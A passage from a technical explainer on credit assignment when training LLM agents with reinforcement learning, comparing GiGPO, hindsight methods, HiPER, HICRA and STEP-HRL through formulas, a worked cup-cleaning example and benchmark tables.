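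ArCHer's stored turns don't go out of date the way HIRO's stored sub-goals do, because it stores the full text of each response, and the environment reacts to that text the same way even after the model changes.

A turn-level critic also has fewer steps in which errors can build up. Zhou and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the worst-case bound on the squared error of the advantages is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times as large for a token-level critic as for a turn-level one, where $L$ is the number of tokens in a response. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the bound is 7.6 times as large.

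The ArCHer paper tests its method on a text-based detective game, two versions of Twenty Questions, a city-guessing game and WebShop, mostly with GPT-2 (about 100 million parameters). ArCHer reached the best final performance on every task except the detective game, where it tied with the best earlier method. In the full version of Twenty Questions, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. ArCHer also reuses old experience, which PPO discards, so better credit assignment is not the only source of this hundredfold gain. PPO improved very slowly, although Zhang's survey describes it as failing to learn.

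Later methods kept the turn as the unit of credit, but many replaced the critic with comparisons between attempts. Zhang describes one exception, Turn-PPO, which keeps a critic and computes PPO's advantages and probability ratios for whole turns. The case for dropping the critic rests on computing requirements as well as accuracy. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on ALFWorld, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (54.4% against 72.8%) but slightly better with a 7-billion-parameter model (80.4% against 77.6%). The experiments on the newer methods below did not include ArCHer, so the evidence that these methods outperform it is indirect.

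### GiGPO compares actions taken in the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, extends GRPO's group comparison from the starting state to every state that occurs more than once in the group. It collects all visits to a state $s$ and compares what followed each one:

$$A_t^{(i)} = A^E_i + \omega\,\frac{R_t^{(i)} - \mathrm{mean}_s(R)}{\mathrm{std}_s(R)}$$

Here $A^E_i$ is GRPO's advantage for attempt $i$, and $R_t^{(i)}$ is the discounted return from turn $t$ onward. The mean and standard deviation cover every visit to the state in which turn $t$ began. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1. They also tried replacing both standard deviations with 1, for the same reason as Dr. GRPO, and this helped on some of the harder tasks.

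Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the cup task. The first succeeds. The second washes the cup but opens the wrong cabinet. The third and fourth search the drawers from the start and never find the cup. With $\gamma = 1$, GRPO gives every turn of the second attempt an advantage of −0.58.

Two attempts reached the cabinets with a clean cup, and their returns were 1 and 0. GiGPO therefore adds 1 to the advantage of opening the right cabinet and subtracts 1 from that of opening the wrong one. Both attempts also passed through the sink, so GiGPO adds 1 for washing the cup in the first attempt and subtracts 1 for washing it in the second. These two terms cancel if the responses are identical, but the terms at the cabinets don't because the actions differ. The decisive turn therefore stands out on average across attempts, though some noise remains on the routine turns.

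Feng and colleagues give an example from WebShop in which an agent opens the wrong item, returns to the search results and then opens the right one. Both clicks came before a success, but the second was closer to the reward, so discounting gives it a higher return. Clicking "next page" in a failed attempt ranks below both.

GiGPO raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 72.8% to 86.7% with the smaller model and from 77.6% to 90.8% with the larger one. Removing either term of the advantage lowered performance. The extra calculations added 0.54 seconds, or roughly 0.15%, to a training iteration that otherwise took about 363 seconds. Later work, such as *State2State* (2026), has used GiGPO as a standard training method.

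### When states don't recur

In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the distinct states in a group of eight attempts occurred only once. Early in training, many states recurred because the agent went in circles. By iteration 140, most states occurred six to eight times, since nearly all the attempts followed the same route.

States may recur less often in other environments. GiGPO needs a rule for deciding whether two states are equivalent, which *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) calls a state identifier. If the rule requires an exact match, a changed advertisement can make two visits to the same web page count as different states. Two agents that fix the same bug with slightly different code also end up in different states. When no state recurs, GiGPO's second term is zero and the method reduces to GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead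 of requiring identical ones.

But a looser matching rule can group states with different prospects. Even an exact match may leave out something important, such as what the agent remembers. For example, two agents may be in the same kitchen, but only one remembers searching the drawers and finding them empty.

### Hindsight credit

Instead of asking what usually follows an action, an algorithm can start from the outcome and ask how likely the action was, given that outcome. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, defined the hindsight distribution $h(a \mid s, y)$, the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it later reached state $y$. Bayes' rule relates this to the ordinary policy:

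$$\frac{h(a \mid s,y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(y \mid s,a)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

The ratio is 1 if the action makes no difference to reaching $y$, above 1 if it helps and below 1 if it gets in the way. When the only reward $R$ comes at the end, in state $y$, and $\gamma = 1$, the advantage of an earlier action is

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{h(a \mid s,y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right) R\right]$$

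where the average covers attempts that follow the ordinary policy from $s$.

Suppose the agent opens the right cabinet 80% of the time and then always succeeds, while opening the wrong cabinet always leads to failure. Given a success, the agent must have opened the right cabinet, so the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the right cabinet and 0 for the wrong one. Subtracting 1 from each ratio and multiplying by the 80% success rate gives advantages of 0.25 × 0.8 = +0.2 and −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. A single successful attempt can therefore count against the wrong cabinet, even though the agent didn't open it. If the agent always washes a dirty cup at the sink, washing has a ratio of 1 and an advantage of zero.

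Estimating $h$ is difficult. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a separate model to predict past actions from later results. Each of a language model's actions is a piece of text, so the number of possible actions is enormous.

### HCAPO asks the model itself

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HCAPO, a method that doesn't require training a second model. HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the agent's prompt and computes the probability the model then assigns to the action the agent took. This gives a score $p_t$ for each turn, averaged over the action's tokens. HCAPO only scores actions the agent has already taken, in a single pass through the model, although Zhang's survey describes it as generating alternative continuations.

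In theory, the next step is to divide $p_t$ by the action's probability without hindsight. HCAPO divides it by the average score in the attempt instead:

$$\rho_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{p_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} p_k},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\right)$$

It multiplies the discounted return by $\rho_t$, normalizes the result within the group and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

This substitution can reward routine actions. Suppose the average score in an attempt is 0.9. If washing the cup has a probability of 0.99 with or without hindsight, its true ratio is 1, but HCAPO gives it 1.1. If hindsight raises the probability of opening the right cabinet from 0.4 to 0.8, its true ratio is 2, but HCAPO gives it 0.89. HCAPO also can't distinguish good turns from bad ones in a failed attempt, because it multiplies each ratio by a return of zero.

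With the larger model, HCAPO still reached 91.4% success in ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO, though its lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues noticed that the model scored the final cleaning action highly but sometimes gave low scores to the steps that prepared for it, such as walking to the right place. Averaging each turn's value with that of the next turn raised the larger model's success rate to 96.9%, but the smaller model's only from 87.0% to 87.2%. The extra pass took about 8.3% of training time.

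### GraphHCA reduces hindsight to counting

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, showed that some tasks don't require an estimate of the hindsight distribution at all. Let $G$ be the event that the attempt succeeds, and let $\Phi(s)$ be the probability of success from state $s$ under the current policy. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{h(a \mid s,G)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(G \mid s,a)}{P(G \mid s)}$$

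The denominator is $\Phi(s)$. If the environment is deterministic, action $a$ always leads to the same next state $s'$. If the chance of success also depends only on the current state, and not on how the agent got there, the numerator is $\Phi(s')$. The ratio and its logarithm are then

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}, \qquad \log\rho(s,a) = \log\Phi(s') - \log\Phi(s)$$

When the final reward is 1 or 0, $\Phi$ is the value function. GraphHCA's credit is therefore a one-turn bootstrapped advantage on a logarithmic scale, and hindsight is another way to get the same information.

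GraphHCA estimates $\Phi$ by counting. It merges identical states from all attempts in a group into one graph and records how often the agent took each action. It then sets $\Phi$ to 1 at success and 0 at failure, and works backward:

$$\hat\Phi(s) = \bar\gamma \sum_a \hat q(a \mid s)\,\hat\Phi(s')$$

Here $\hat q(a \mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ in which the agent chose $a$. The discount $\bar\gamma$ is 0.95, which favors shorter routes and guarantees a unique solution even if the graph contains loops. A floor of 0.01 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. GraphHCA then standardizes the credit across all actions taken from the same state and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

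If we ignore the discount, the chance of success in the four attempts at the cup task is 0.25 at the start and 0.5 once the agent has walked to the counter. It stays at 0.5 until the agent opens a cabinet, then becomes 1 or 0. The second attempt gets the following advantages.

| Turn | Action in the second attempt | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks to the counter | −0.58 | −1.15 | +0.42 |
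| 2 | picks up the cup | −0.58 | −1.58 | −0.58 |
| 3 | goes to the sink | −0.58 | −1.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 | washes the cup | −0.58 | −1.58 | −0.58 |
| 5 | opens the wrong cabinet | −0.58 | −1.58 | −1.58 |
| 6 | leaves the cup there | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

GraphHCA gives positive credit for walking to the counter, although this attempt failed, because another attempt succeeded from there. It also singles out the wrong cabinet. Washing the cup still gets −0.58, which comes entirely from the GRPO term. When Zhu and colleagues removed that term, the smaller model's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 92.5%, so the whole-attempt signal is useful despite such errors. If all four attempts had failed, neither term would have provided any signal.

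### Results and requirements

Zhu and colleagues report the following success rates, in percent, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. GraphGPO, a related method, credits a turn for bringing the agent closer to success along the shortest route in the graph.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| GiGPO | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
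| HCAPO, no smoothing | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO | 91.0 | 94.1 | 81.3 | 82.0 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

GraphHCA's advantage is clearest in ALFWorld with the smaller model. With the larger model, HCAPO with smoothing matches GraphHCA's 96.9% in ALFWorld, and the three graph and state-matching methods score almost the same in WebShop. The HCAPO row repeats Tan and colleagues' published figures and isn't directly comparable with the other rows. In this table, HCAPO scores below GRPO in WebShop with the larger model, whereas in Tan and colleagues' own comparison it was 7.7 points ahead.

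Averaging over each state's observed continuations helps explain GraphHCA's lead over GraphGPO. When Zhu and colleagues used the best continuation instead, GraphHCA's success in ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%. Valuing states by the shortest route gives the same value to a state from which one attempt in ten succeeded and a state from which nine in ten did, if the successes took equally long.

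The methods differ more in what they require than in how well they score.

| Method | Source of a turn's credit | What it requires | Reported extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArCHer | learned estimate of the return | a trained critic | training and storing the critic |
| GiGPO | later returns from the same state | recurring states | 0.54 seconds per iteration |
| HCAPO | action's probability given success | an extra model pass | 8.3% of training time |
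| GraphHCA | change in the chance of success | recurring states and deterministic transitions | 0.138 seconds per iteration |

GraphHCA took up 0.062% of an iteration, and Zhu and colleagues put HCAPO's extra pass at about 10 seconds. GraphHCA requires deterministic transitions, which limits its use outside simulations. If a search sometimes times out, the next state depends partly on chance, and GraphHCA would attribute the timeout to the agent's action even though the agent couldn't have prevented it.

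GiGPO, HCAPO and GraphHCA also give every token in a turn the same advantage. If the agent reasons correctly that the cup belongs in cabinet 1 and then opens cabinet 2, the update penalizes the reasoning along with the action. Wang and colleagues found a related problem. Agents rewarded only for success produced reasoning that didn't match the state of the environment.

The main tests used fairly short tasks, limited to 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. In long programming tasks, where agents seldom produce identical code, GiGPO and GraphHCA would often have nothing to compare. A critic or HCAPO's extra pass would still provide a signal, but the accuracy of that signal over a hundred turns is unknown.

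## How can a language model's plan be credited separately from its execution?

GiGPO and the hindsight methods assign a single advantage to all the text in a turn, so they can't credit a sub-goal separately from the action that follows it. In HiPER, Peng and colleagues have the model write its sub-goal in a separate part of each response so that the sub-goal can have its own advantage.

### Three decisions in one response

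At each turn, HiPER prompts the model with the task, its recent history and its current sub-goal. The model outputs three labeled blocks. The first contains only KEEP or SWITCH. The second contains the sub-goal, which the model copies after KEEP and replaces after SWITCH. The third contains an action that the environment allows. In one ALFWorld attempt, the agent generated the sub-goal "find and cool a cup", kept it while searching three countertops, and switched to a new one after taking a cup.

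A single language model writes all three blocks. It writes them in order, so the sub-goal can depend on the decision to switch, and the action can depend on the sub-goal. Let $q_t$ be 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, $g_t$ the sub-goal and $a_t$ the action. The policy gradient then has three parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\sum_t\Bigl[A_t^{sw}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(q_t\mid s_t,g_{t-1}) + q_t A_t^{hi}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(g_t\mid s_t) + A_t^{lo}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,g_t)\Bigr]$$

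The factor $q_t$ removes the middle term after KEEP, because copying a sub-goal involves no choice. The three advantages are for switching, planning and execution, and HiPER has to estimate all of them from the same final reward.

To credit a plan separately from its execution, HiPER trains a critic with two outputs. $V_{hi}(s)$ is the expected return when the agent is about to choose a new sub-goal in state $s$. $V_{lo}(s,g)$ is the expected return when the agent is in state $s$ and already pursuing sub-goal $g$. The outputs share one network, so HiPER needs only about 0.8% more memory per GPU than PPO.

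Suppose segment $k$ starts at turn $b_k$ and lasts $d_k$ turns. For the actions, HiPER applies GAE within the segment:

$$\delta_t^{lo} = r_t + \gamma V'_t - V_{lo}(s_t,g_k), \qquad \hat A_t^{lo} = \sum_{l=t}^{b_{k+1}-1}(\gamma\lambda)^{l-t}\,\delta_l^{lo}$$

Inside the segment, $V'_t$ is the lower-level value of the next state, $V_{lo}(s_{t+1},g_k)$. On the segment's last turn, it is $V_{hi}(s_{b_{k+1}})$, the upper-level value of the state where the next segment starts. The sum stops there, so an action gets credit for the rest of its segment and for the state in which the segment ends, but not for anything that happens later.

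For a sub-goal, HiPER treats the whole segment as one step, as the options framework does:

$$\delta_k^{hi} = R_k + \gamma^{d_k}V_{hi}(s_{b_{k+1}}) - V_{hi}(s_{b_k}), \qquad \hat A_k^{hi} = \delta_k^{hi} + \gamma^{d_k}\lambda\,\hat A_{k+1}^{hi}$$

$R_k$ is the discounted sum of the rewards within the segment. The sum for plans, unlike the sum for actions, continues to the end of the attempt.

The switching advantage compares a fresh choice with the old sub-goal in the same state:

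$$\hat A_t^{sw} = (q_t-\beta_t)\bigl(V_{hi}(s_t) - V_{lo}(s_t,g_{t-1})\bigr)$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the probability that the model switches sub-goals. Suppose the agent has just picked up the cup. Choosing a new sub-goal has a value of 0.7, and continuing to "find the cup" has a value of 0.4. If $\beta_t$ is 0.6, switching has an advantage of 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.12 and keeping the current sub-goal has an advantage of −0.6 × 0.3 = −0.18.

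Hamidi and colleagues explain that HiPER standardizes the three sets of advantages separately before the update, which puts them on a common scale. PPO's clipped objective then applies each set to its own block of text.

### The failed cup attempt with two levels

In the failed attempt, the agent finds and washes the cup but opens the wrong cabinet. Suppose its third sub-goal had named the right cabinet. The upper-level values at the start of the three segments are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The lower-level values are the same as in the first cup example, and there is no discount. The advantages before standardization are as follows.

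| Decision | Critic's value | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sub-goal: find the cup** | 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| walks to the counter | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| picks up the cup | 0.6 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| **Sub-goal: clean the cup** | 0.7 | +0.10 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| goes to the sink | 0.7 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| washes the cup | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sub-goal: put it in the right cabinet** | 0.8 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
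| opens the wrong cabinet | 0.9 | −0.60 | −0.89 | −0.90 |
| leaves the cup there | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the first two sub-goals get positive credit and only the third gets blame, while with $\lambda = 1$ all three get blame. Peng and colleagues used 0.95 at both levels, which gives the sub-goals almost the same credit as $\lambda = 1$ because $\lambda$ reduces the influence of later results once per decision, and only two decisions follow the first sub-goal. When there are few upper-level decisions, the final reward therefore reaches the early ones quickly, but it is harder to confine blame to one of them.

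The actions in the first two segments, by contrast, do not get a negative advantage at any value of $\lambda$, because the final failure lies outside their segments. That is the right result here, but it depends on the critic's estimates of 0.7 and 0.8 at the segment boundaries.

Suppose the agent had picked up a plate instead of the cup, and the critic still valued the next segment's first state at 0.7. Picking up the plate would get +0.10 even though it had already ruined the attempt, and it would keep getting positive credit until the critic learned that a plate leads to failure. Flat GAE with $\lambda = 1$ uses the actual return, so it would have penalized the action at once. HiPER's execution advantage can't be set to do this, because it bootstraps at the end of every segment except the last. HiPER is unusual in this respect, since *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang,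 Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that nearly all methods for training language models use full returns.

The table also shows how well HiPER distinguishes a bad sub-goal from a good one that the agent ignored. If the third sub-goal had named the wrong cabinet, $V_{lo}$ might have been 0.1 instead of 0.9. With $\lambda = 1$, opening that cabinet would then get an advantage of only −0.10, so an action that follows a bad sub-goal gets little blame. The sub-goal gets −0.80 whether it was bad or ignored, because its advantage doesn't depend on $V_{lo}$. A good sub-goal's average advantage recovers over many attempts, since it usually leads to success, but each estimate includes noise from the actions taken under it.

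The critic could supply a cleaner comparison, $V_{lo}(s,g) - V_{hi}(s)$, which would be +0.1 for the right cabinet and −0.7 for the wrong one. HiPER makes this kind of comparison only for switching, where the estimate uses only the critic and no observed reward. The comparison is difficult because the critic fits $V_{hi}$ only in states where the agent switched, and $V_{lo}$ only for the sub-goal that the agent went on to follow. At each turn, one of the two values is therefore for the choice that the agent didn't make, and the critic has to estimate it by generalizing from other attempts.

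### What the variance theorem covers

Peng and colleagues proved that the variance of HiPER's execution advantage is no higher than that of a flat advantage computed from the same trajectories. The bootstrap reduces variance by replacing the random return after the segment with its average. The baseline $V_{lo}(s,g)$ also reduces it because it depends on both the state and the sub-goal, whereas a flat critic depends only on the state.

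The proof assumes a fixed policy, returns of finite variance, exact critics and $\lambda = 1$ for both methods. Flat GAE is noisiest at $\lambda = 1$, so the theorem doesn't compare HiPER with a flat agent that also bootstraps. It also doesn't cover the noise in the planning advantage, which at $\lambda = 1$ is the full return minus $V_{hi}$.

A companion theorem shows that the whole gradient estimate is unbiased if the critics are exact and $\lambda = 1$. The experiments used a learned critic and $\lambda = 0.95$, so neither result guarantees that HiPER's updates were better than PPO's.

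### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes for 150 iterations. The flat methods used the common ReAct format, in which the model reasons and then acts at each turn. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
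| GRPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

HiPER also learned faster. With the larger model, it passed 80% in ALFWorld after about 50 iterations, while PPO and GRPO needed roughly 140. The evidence is weakest for WebShop with the smaller model, where HiPER led GiGPO by 4 points but its own results had a standard deviation of 9. Some of the baseline figures, including all of GiGPO's, come from Feng and colleagues' paper rather than new runs.

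Baseline scores also vary between papers. In ALFWorld, Feng and colleagues' PPO score with the smaller model was almost 14 points lower than the one here. With a model of that size, GraphHCA, which has no explicit sub-goals, scored about the same as HiPER in ALFWorld and about 10 points higher in WebShop, so such scores do not require an explicit hierarchy.

### How much comes from the format?

HiPER changes both what the model writes and how training assigns credit. To separate the two changes, Peng and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model in ALFWorld using flat methods with the plan format. The model wrote sub-goals, but each method computed advantages as usual.

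| Method | ReAct format | Plan format | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.3 | 2.9 | −5.4 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 | +13.1 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 | −1.3 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 | +4.4 |
| HiPER | — | 95.3 | — |

The plan format made the untrained model worse, perhaps because a small model struggles to follow the instructions. After training, it helped PPO a great deal, GiGPO somewhat and GRPO not at all. PPO is the natural comparison for HiPER because both use a critic. HiPER scored 27.1 points higher than ordinary PPO, with the format accounting for 13.1 points and everything else for 14.0. HiPER leads GiGPO with the plan format by 4.2 points, close to the standard deviation of GiGPO's runs (3.6).

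Peng and colleagues emphasize HiPER's gains on tasks with several dependent stages. In one such task, the agent must find two objects and put both away. HiPER succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 76.4% for ordinary GiGPO and 92.9% for GiGPO with the plan format, so writing sub-goals was enough to close the gap. HiPER's remaining lead came mostly from tasks that involve cooling an object, where it scored 96.7% against 76.8%, and from those that involve heating one.

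The 14 points that don't come from the format also have two possible causes. Only HiPER was trained with a penalty for each KEEP, which Peng and colleagues added to stop the agent from following one sub-goal for a whole attempt. Without the penalty, HiPER's success rate was 76.6%, below that of PPO with the plan format. With penalties from 0.1 to 0.5, it ranged from 90.9% to 95.3% and was highest at 0.3.

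That penalty can exceed the reward of 10 for success, since an agent that kept its sub-goal on 49 of 50 turns would lose 14.7. It also favors short attempts, because an agent that finishes sooner has fewer turns on which to write KEEP. Isolating the effect of the advantage estimates would require a comparison with PPO using the plan format and the same penalty. Without that comparison, the ablation shows that the complete method works but not that its credit assignment produced the last 14 points.

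Hamidi and colleagues independently ran HiPER's released code with the KEEP penalty set to zero. With Qwen3-0.6B, HiPER reached 83.3% in ALFWorld, compared with 59.1% for GiGPO and 37.5% for GRPO. In WebShop, HiPER reached 61.4%, GiGPO 51.3% and GRPO 44.7%. HiPER can therefore do well without the penalty, at least with this model. But GiGPO and GRPO ran as flat agents, so these gaps again combine the effects of the format and the estimator.

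The new runs also exposed a problem with relying on a written format. By the end of one HiPER run, only 1.6% of the outputs were valid, so the training program could no longer read most of the keep-or-switch decisions. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, HiPER scored well above GiGPO's 12.5% in ALFWorld, but only STAC exceeded 2% in WebShop.

The size of the critic matters too, as the cup example suggests. When Peng and colleagues paired the 1.5B model with a 0.5B-parameter critic, success in ALFWorld fell from 95.3% to 87.5% overall, and from 91.3% to 39.3% on the two-object tasks. The 7B model lost little with a 1.5B critic, scoring 96.1% instead of 97.4%.

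HiPER gives the planning advantage to whatever the model writes in the sub-goal block, regardless of its content. The prompt asks for an objective that takes a few actions, but the estimator doesn't enforce this. If the model writes "go to the sink" in that block and replaces it on the next turn, the text gets planning credit even though it describes a single action. In Hamidi and colleagues' runs, HiPER often replaced its sub-goals after one turn, so much of what it credited as planning covered only one action.

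Jin and colleagues' HiMAC separates planning from execution more strictly by having the planner write the full list of sub-goals before execution begins. It reached 84.3% on the two-object tasks with a 1.5B model. However, HiMAC can't adjust the plan to what the agent finds along the way, whereas HiPER can revise its sub-goal at any turn.

### Giving extra weight to planning phrases

A model's plan may also appear in the middle of its reasoning, with no separate block to mark it. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models that solve mathematics problems in a single response. They divided the tokens into planning tokens, which make up phrases such as "let's try a different approach", and execution tokens, which are all the rest, including calculations.

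Hierarchy-aware credit assignment (HICRA) finds planning phrases by how often they recur. It collects phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, groups those with similar meanings, and keeps the 20% of groups whose phrases appear in the most solutions. The rationale is that strategic phrases recur across many problems, whereas a particular calculation belongs to one.

HICRA starts from GRPO's advantage $\hat A$, without the division by the standard deviation. For planning tokens only, it changes this to

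$$\hat A^{HICRA} = \hat A + \alpha\,\lvert\hat A\rvert, \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

In a group where half the solutions succeed, a planning token gets +0.6 instead of +0.5 after a success and −0.4 instead of −0.5 after a failure. Execution tokens keep +0.5 and −0.5.

Unlike HiPER, HICRA doesn't estimate whether the plan was good, since the sign of the advantage still depends only on the final answer. It also favors planning phrases even when they have no effect on success. If such a phrase appears equally often in correct and incorrect solutions, ordinary GRPO's updates cancel on average, but HICRA's leave a net push of +0.1 per token. Wang and colleagues intend this to make the model explore more strategies. But in a failed solution with a bad plan and perfect arithmetic, HICRA penalizes the words of the plan less than the arithmetic.

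They justify the emphasis on planning with measurements from eight models. In many of them, the model first came to assign high probability to its execution tokens, and then its planning phrases kept growing more varied as accuracy improved. They also had GPT-4o classify the errors in failed solutions, and strategy errors fell more during training than other errors. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that once a model can calculate reliably, its choice of approach limits its performance.

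HICRA usually improved on GRPO, though not everywhere. The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GRPO | 68.5 | 60.0 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | HICRA | 73.1 | 65.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 24.9 | 23.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | HICRA | 31.0 | 27.6 | 48.1 |
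| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 8.9 | 0.5 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HICRA | 8.3 | 0.8 | 21.2 |

With Llama, HICRA was ahead on four of six tests and behind on two. On Qwen2.5-7B, it beat GRPO on all six but tied with ORZ, an earlier open training recipe, on four. Training with a bonus for uncertainty in every token reached only 57.4% on Math500, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 80.2% for HICRA, so extra exploration alone doesn't explain the gain.

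The model's uncertainty is also a poor way to identify planning tokens. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens the model was least certain about, but fewer than 10% of those uncertain tokens belonged to planning phrases. Many of the others were choices of wording that didn't affect the solution.

The phrase list also has a weakness, because the published version includes "but", "so", "now" and "need to". If an agent in the cup task writes "now I need to open cabinet 2", HICRA reduces the penalty on "now" and "need to" but applies the full penalty to "cabinet 2", where the mistake is. Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the phrases at random and found the same trends in their measurements of training. This supports the measurements but doesn't test whether the gains in accuracy depend on the phrases being strategic.

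Zhang argues that the distinction between planning and routine execution is even sharper in agents that act over many turns. HICRA's tests don't cover such agents. Word frequency may be less useful for them because routine phrases such as "go to the" also recur across tasks.

### A separate reward for each level

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the feudal solution and gives the two levels different rewards. In its method, STEP-HRL, the lower level gets 1 when it completes its sub-task and 0 otherwise. The upper level gets the sum of the environment's rewards during the sub-task.

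A single language model chooses the next sub-task, chooses each action, and after every action updates a short summary of progress within the sub-task. The lower level receives only the sub-task, the latest observation and this summary. The upper level receives the task, the list of completed sub-tasks, the last summary and the current observation. Neither level needs the full history, so the input stays about the same length however long the attempt lasts. *HIPIF* (2026) similarly condenses the history of each completed sub-goal, but it trains the sub-goal decisions with GRPO.

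STEP-HRL learns from stored attempts in two stages. The model first imitates expert demonstrations. It then learns from a mixture of these and about twice as many attempts of its own, roughly a quarter of which failed. Each role has its own critic, which learns $Q$ and $V$ from single steps by bootstrapping. The policy then minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,u)}{\beta}\right)\log\pi_\theta(u\mid s)\right]$$

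where $u$ is a sub-task, an action or a summary, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the advantage matters. With $\beta = 1$, an output with an advantage of +0.5 gets a weight of 1.65, and one with −0.5 gets 0.61. The weight is never negative, so the model still imitates poor decisions, only less strongly.

The summaries get credit in the same way, which neither HiPER nor HICRA provides for. If a summary omits that the agent has already searched a drawer, the next action may be a sensible response to bad information.

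Zhen and colleagues compared STEP-HRL with GLIDER, an earlier hierarchical method that also learns from stored attempts. The table shows results on tasks that differ from the training tasks. ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments, gives partial scores, and the ALFWorld figures are success rates.

| Model | GLIDER, ScienceWorld | STEP-HRL, ScienceWorld | GLIDER, ALFWorld | STEP-HRL, ALFWorld |
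|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.1 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 58.5 | 74.1 | 70.9 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.3 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 97.8 |

A Llama model with 1 billion parameters still reached 89.6% in ALFWorld, but scored only 49.8 in ScienceWorld. With the 8B model, STEP-HRL solved all tasks of five types in ALFWorld and 82.4% of those with two objects.

Credit assignment explains only part of these gains. Imitation alone already outperformed the earlier methods. In ScienceWorld, removing the hierarchy or the reinforcement learning made results worse, but the progress summary mattered most. Zhen and colleagues argue that many states look identical without it, so a critic can't assign them different values. The figures also aren't comparable with HiPER's, because HiPER learned from its own attempts without demonstrations.

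Here, the boundary between plan and execution comes from outside the agent. The language model DeepSeek, together with hand-written rules, divided the demonstrations into sub-tasks and wrote the progress summaries. ScienceWorld's tasks differ so much that each category needed its own prompt and way of dividing the work. After training, the lower level predicts when a sub-task is complete, in the same output as its action. If it marks the cleaning of a cup as complete too early, the upper level moves on to the cabinet with a dirty cup, and this error can also bias the critics that learn from the attempt.

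## When an orchestrator delegates to sub-agents, which of them earned the reward?

An orchestrator is a language-model agent that hands parts of its task to sub-agents. Each sub-agent is a separate run of a language model with its own instructions, tools and history, and several can work at once. The sub-agents send back short reports, and the orchestrator combines them into a final result. In the cup task, one sub-agent might find and wash the cup while another works out which cabinet it belongs in.

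If the cup ends up in the right cabinet, both sub-agents may have done well, or the second may have named the wrong cabinet and the orchestrator noticed the mistake. A failure is just as ambiguous, because the cup may be clean but in the wrong place.

The orchestrator's choices also determine which sub-agents exist to receive credit. Suppose it creates no sub-agents in one attempt, two in the next and five in a third. GRPO can compare the final rewards, but the fifth sub-agent has no counterpart in the other attempts. If the orchestrator never sends a sub-agent to check the cabinets, training produces no evidence of how useful that would have been. The decision to delegate therefore needs separate credit from the delegated work.

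### One reward for the whole team

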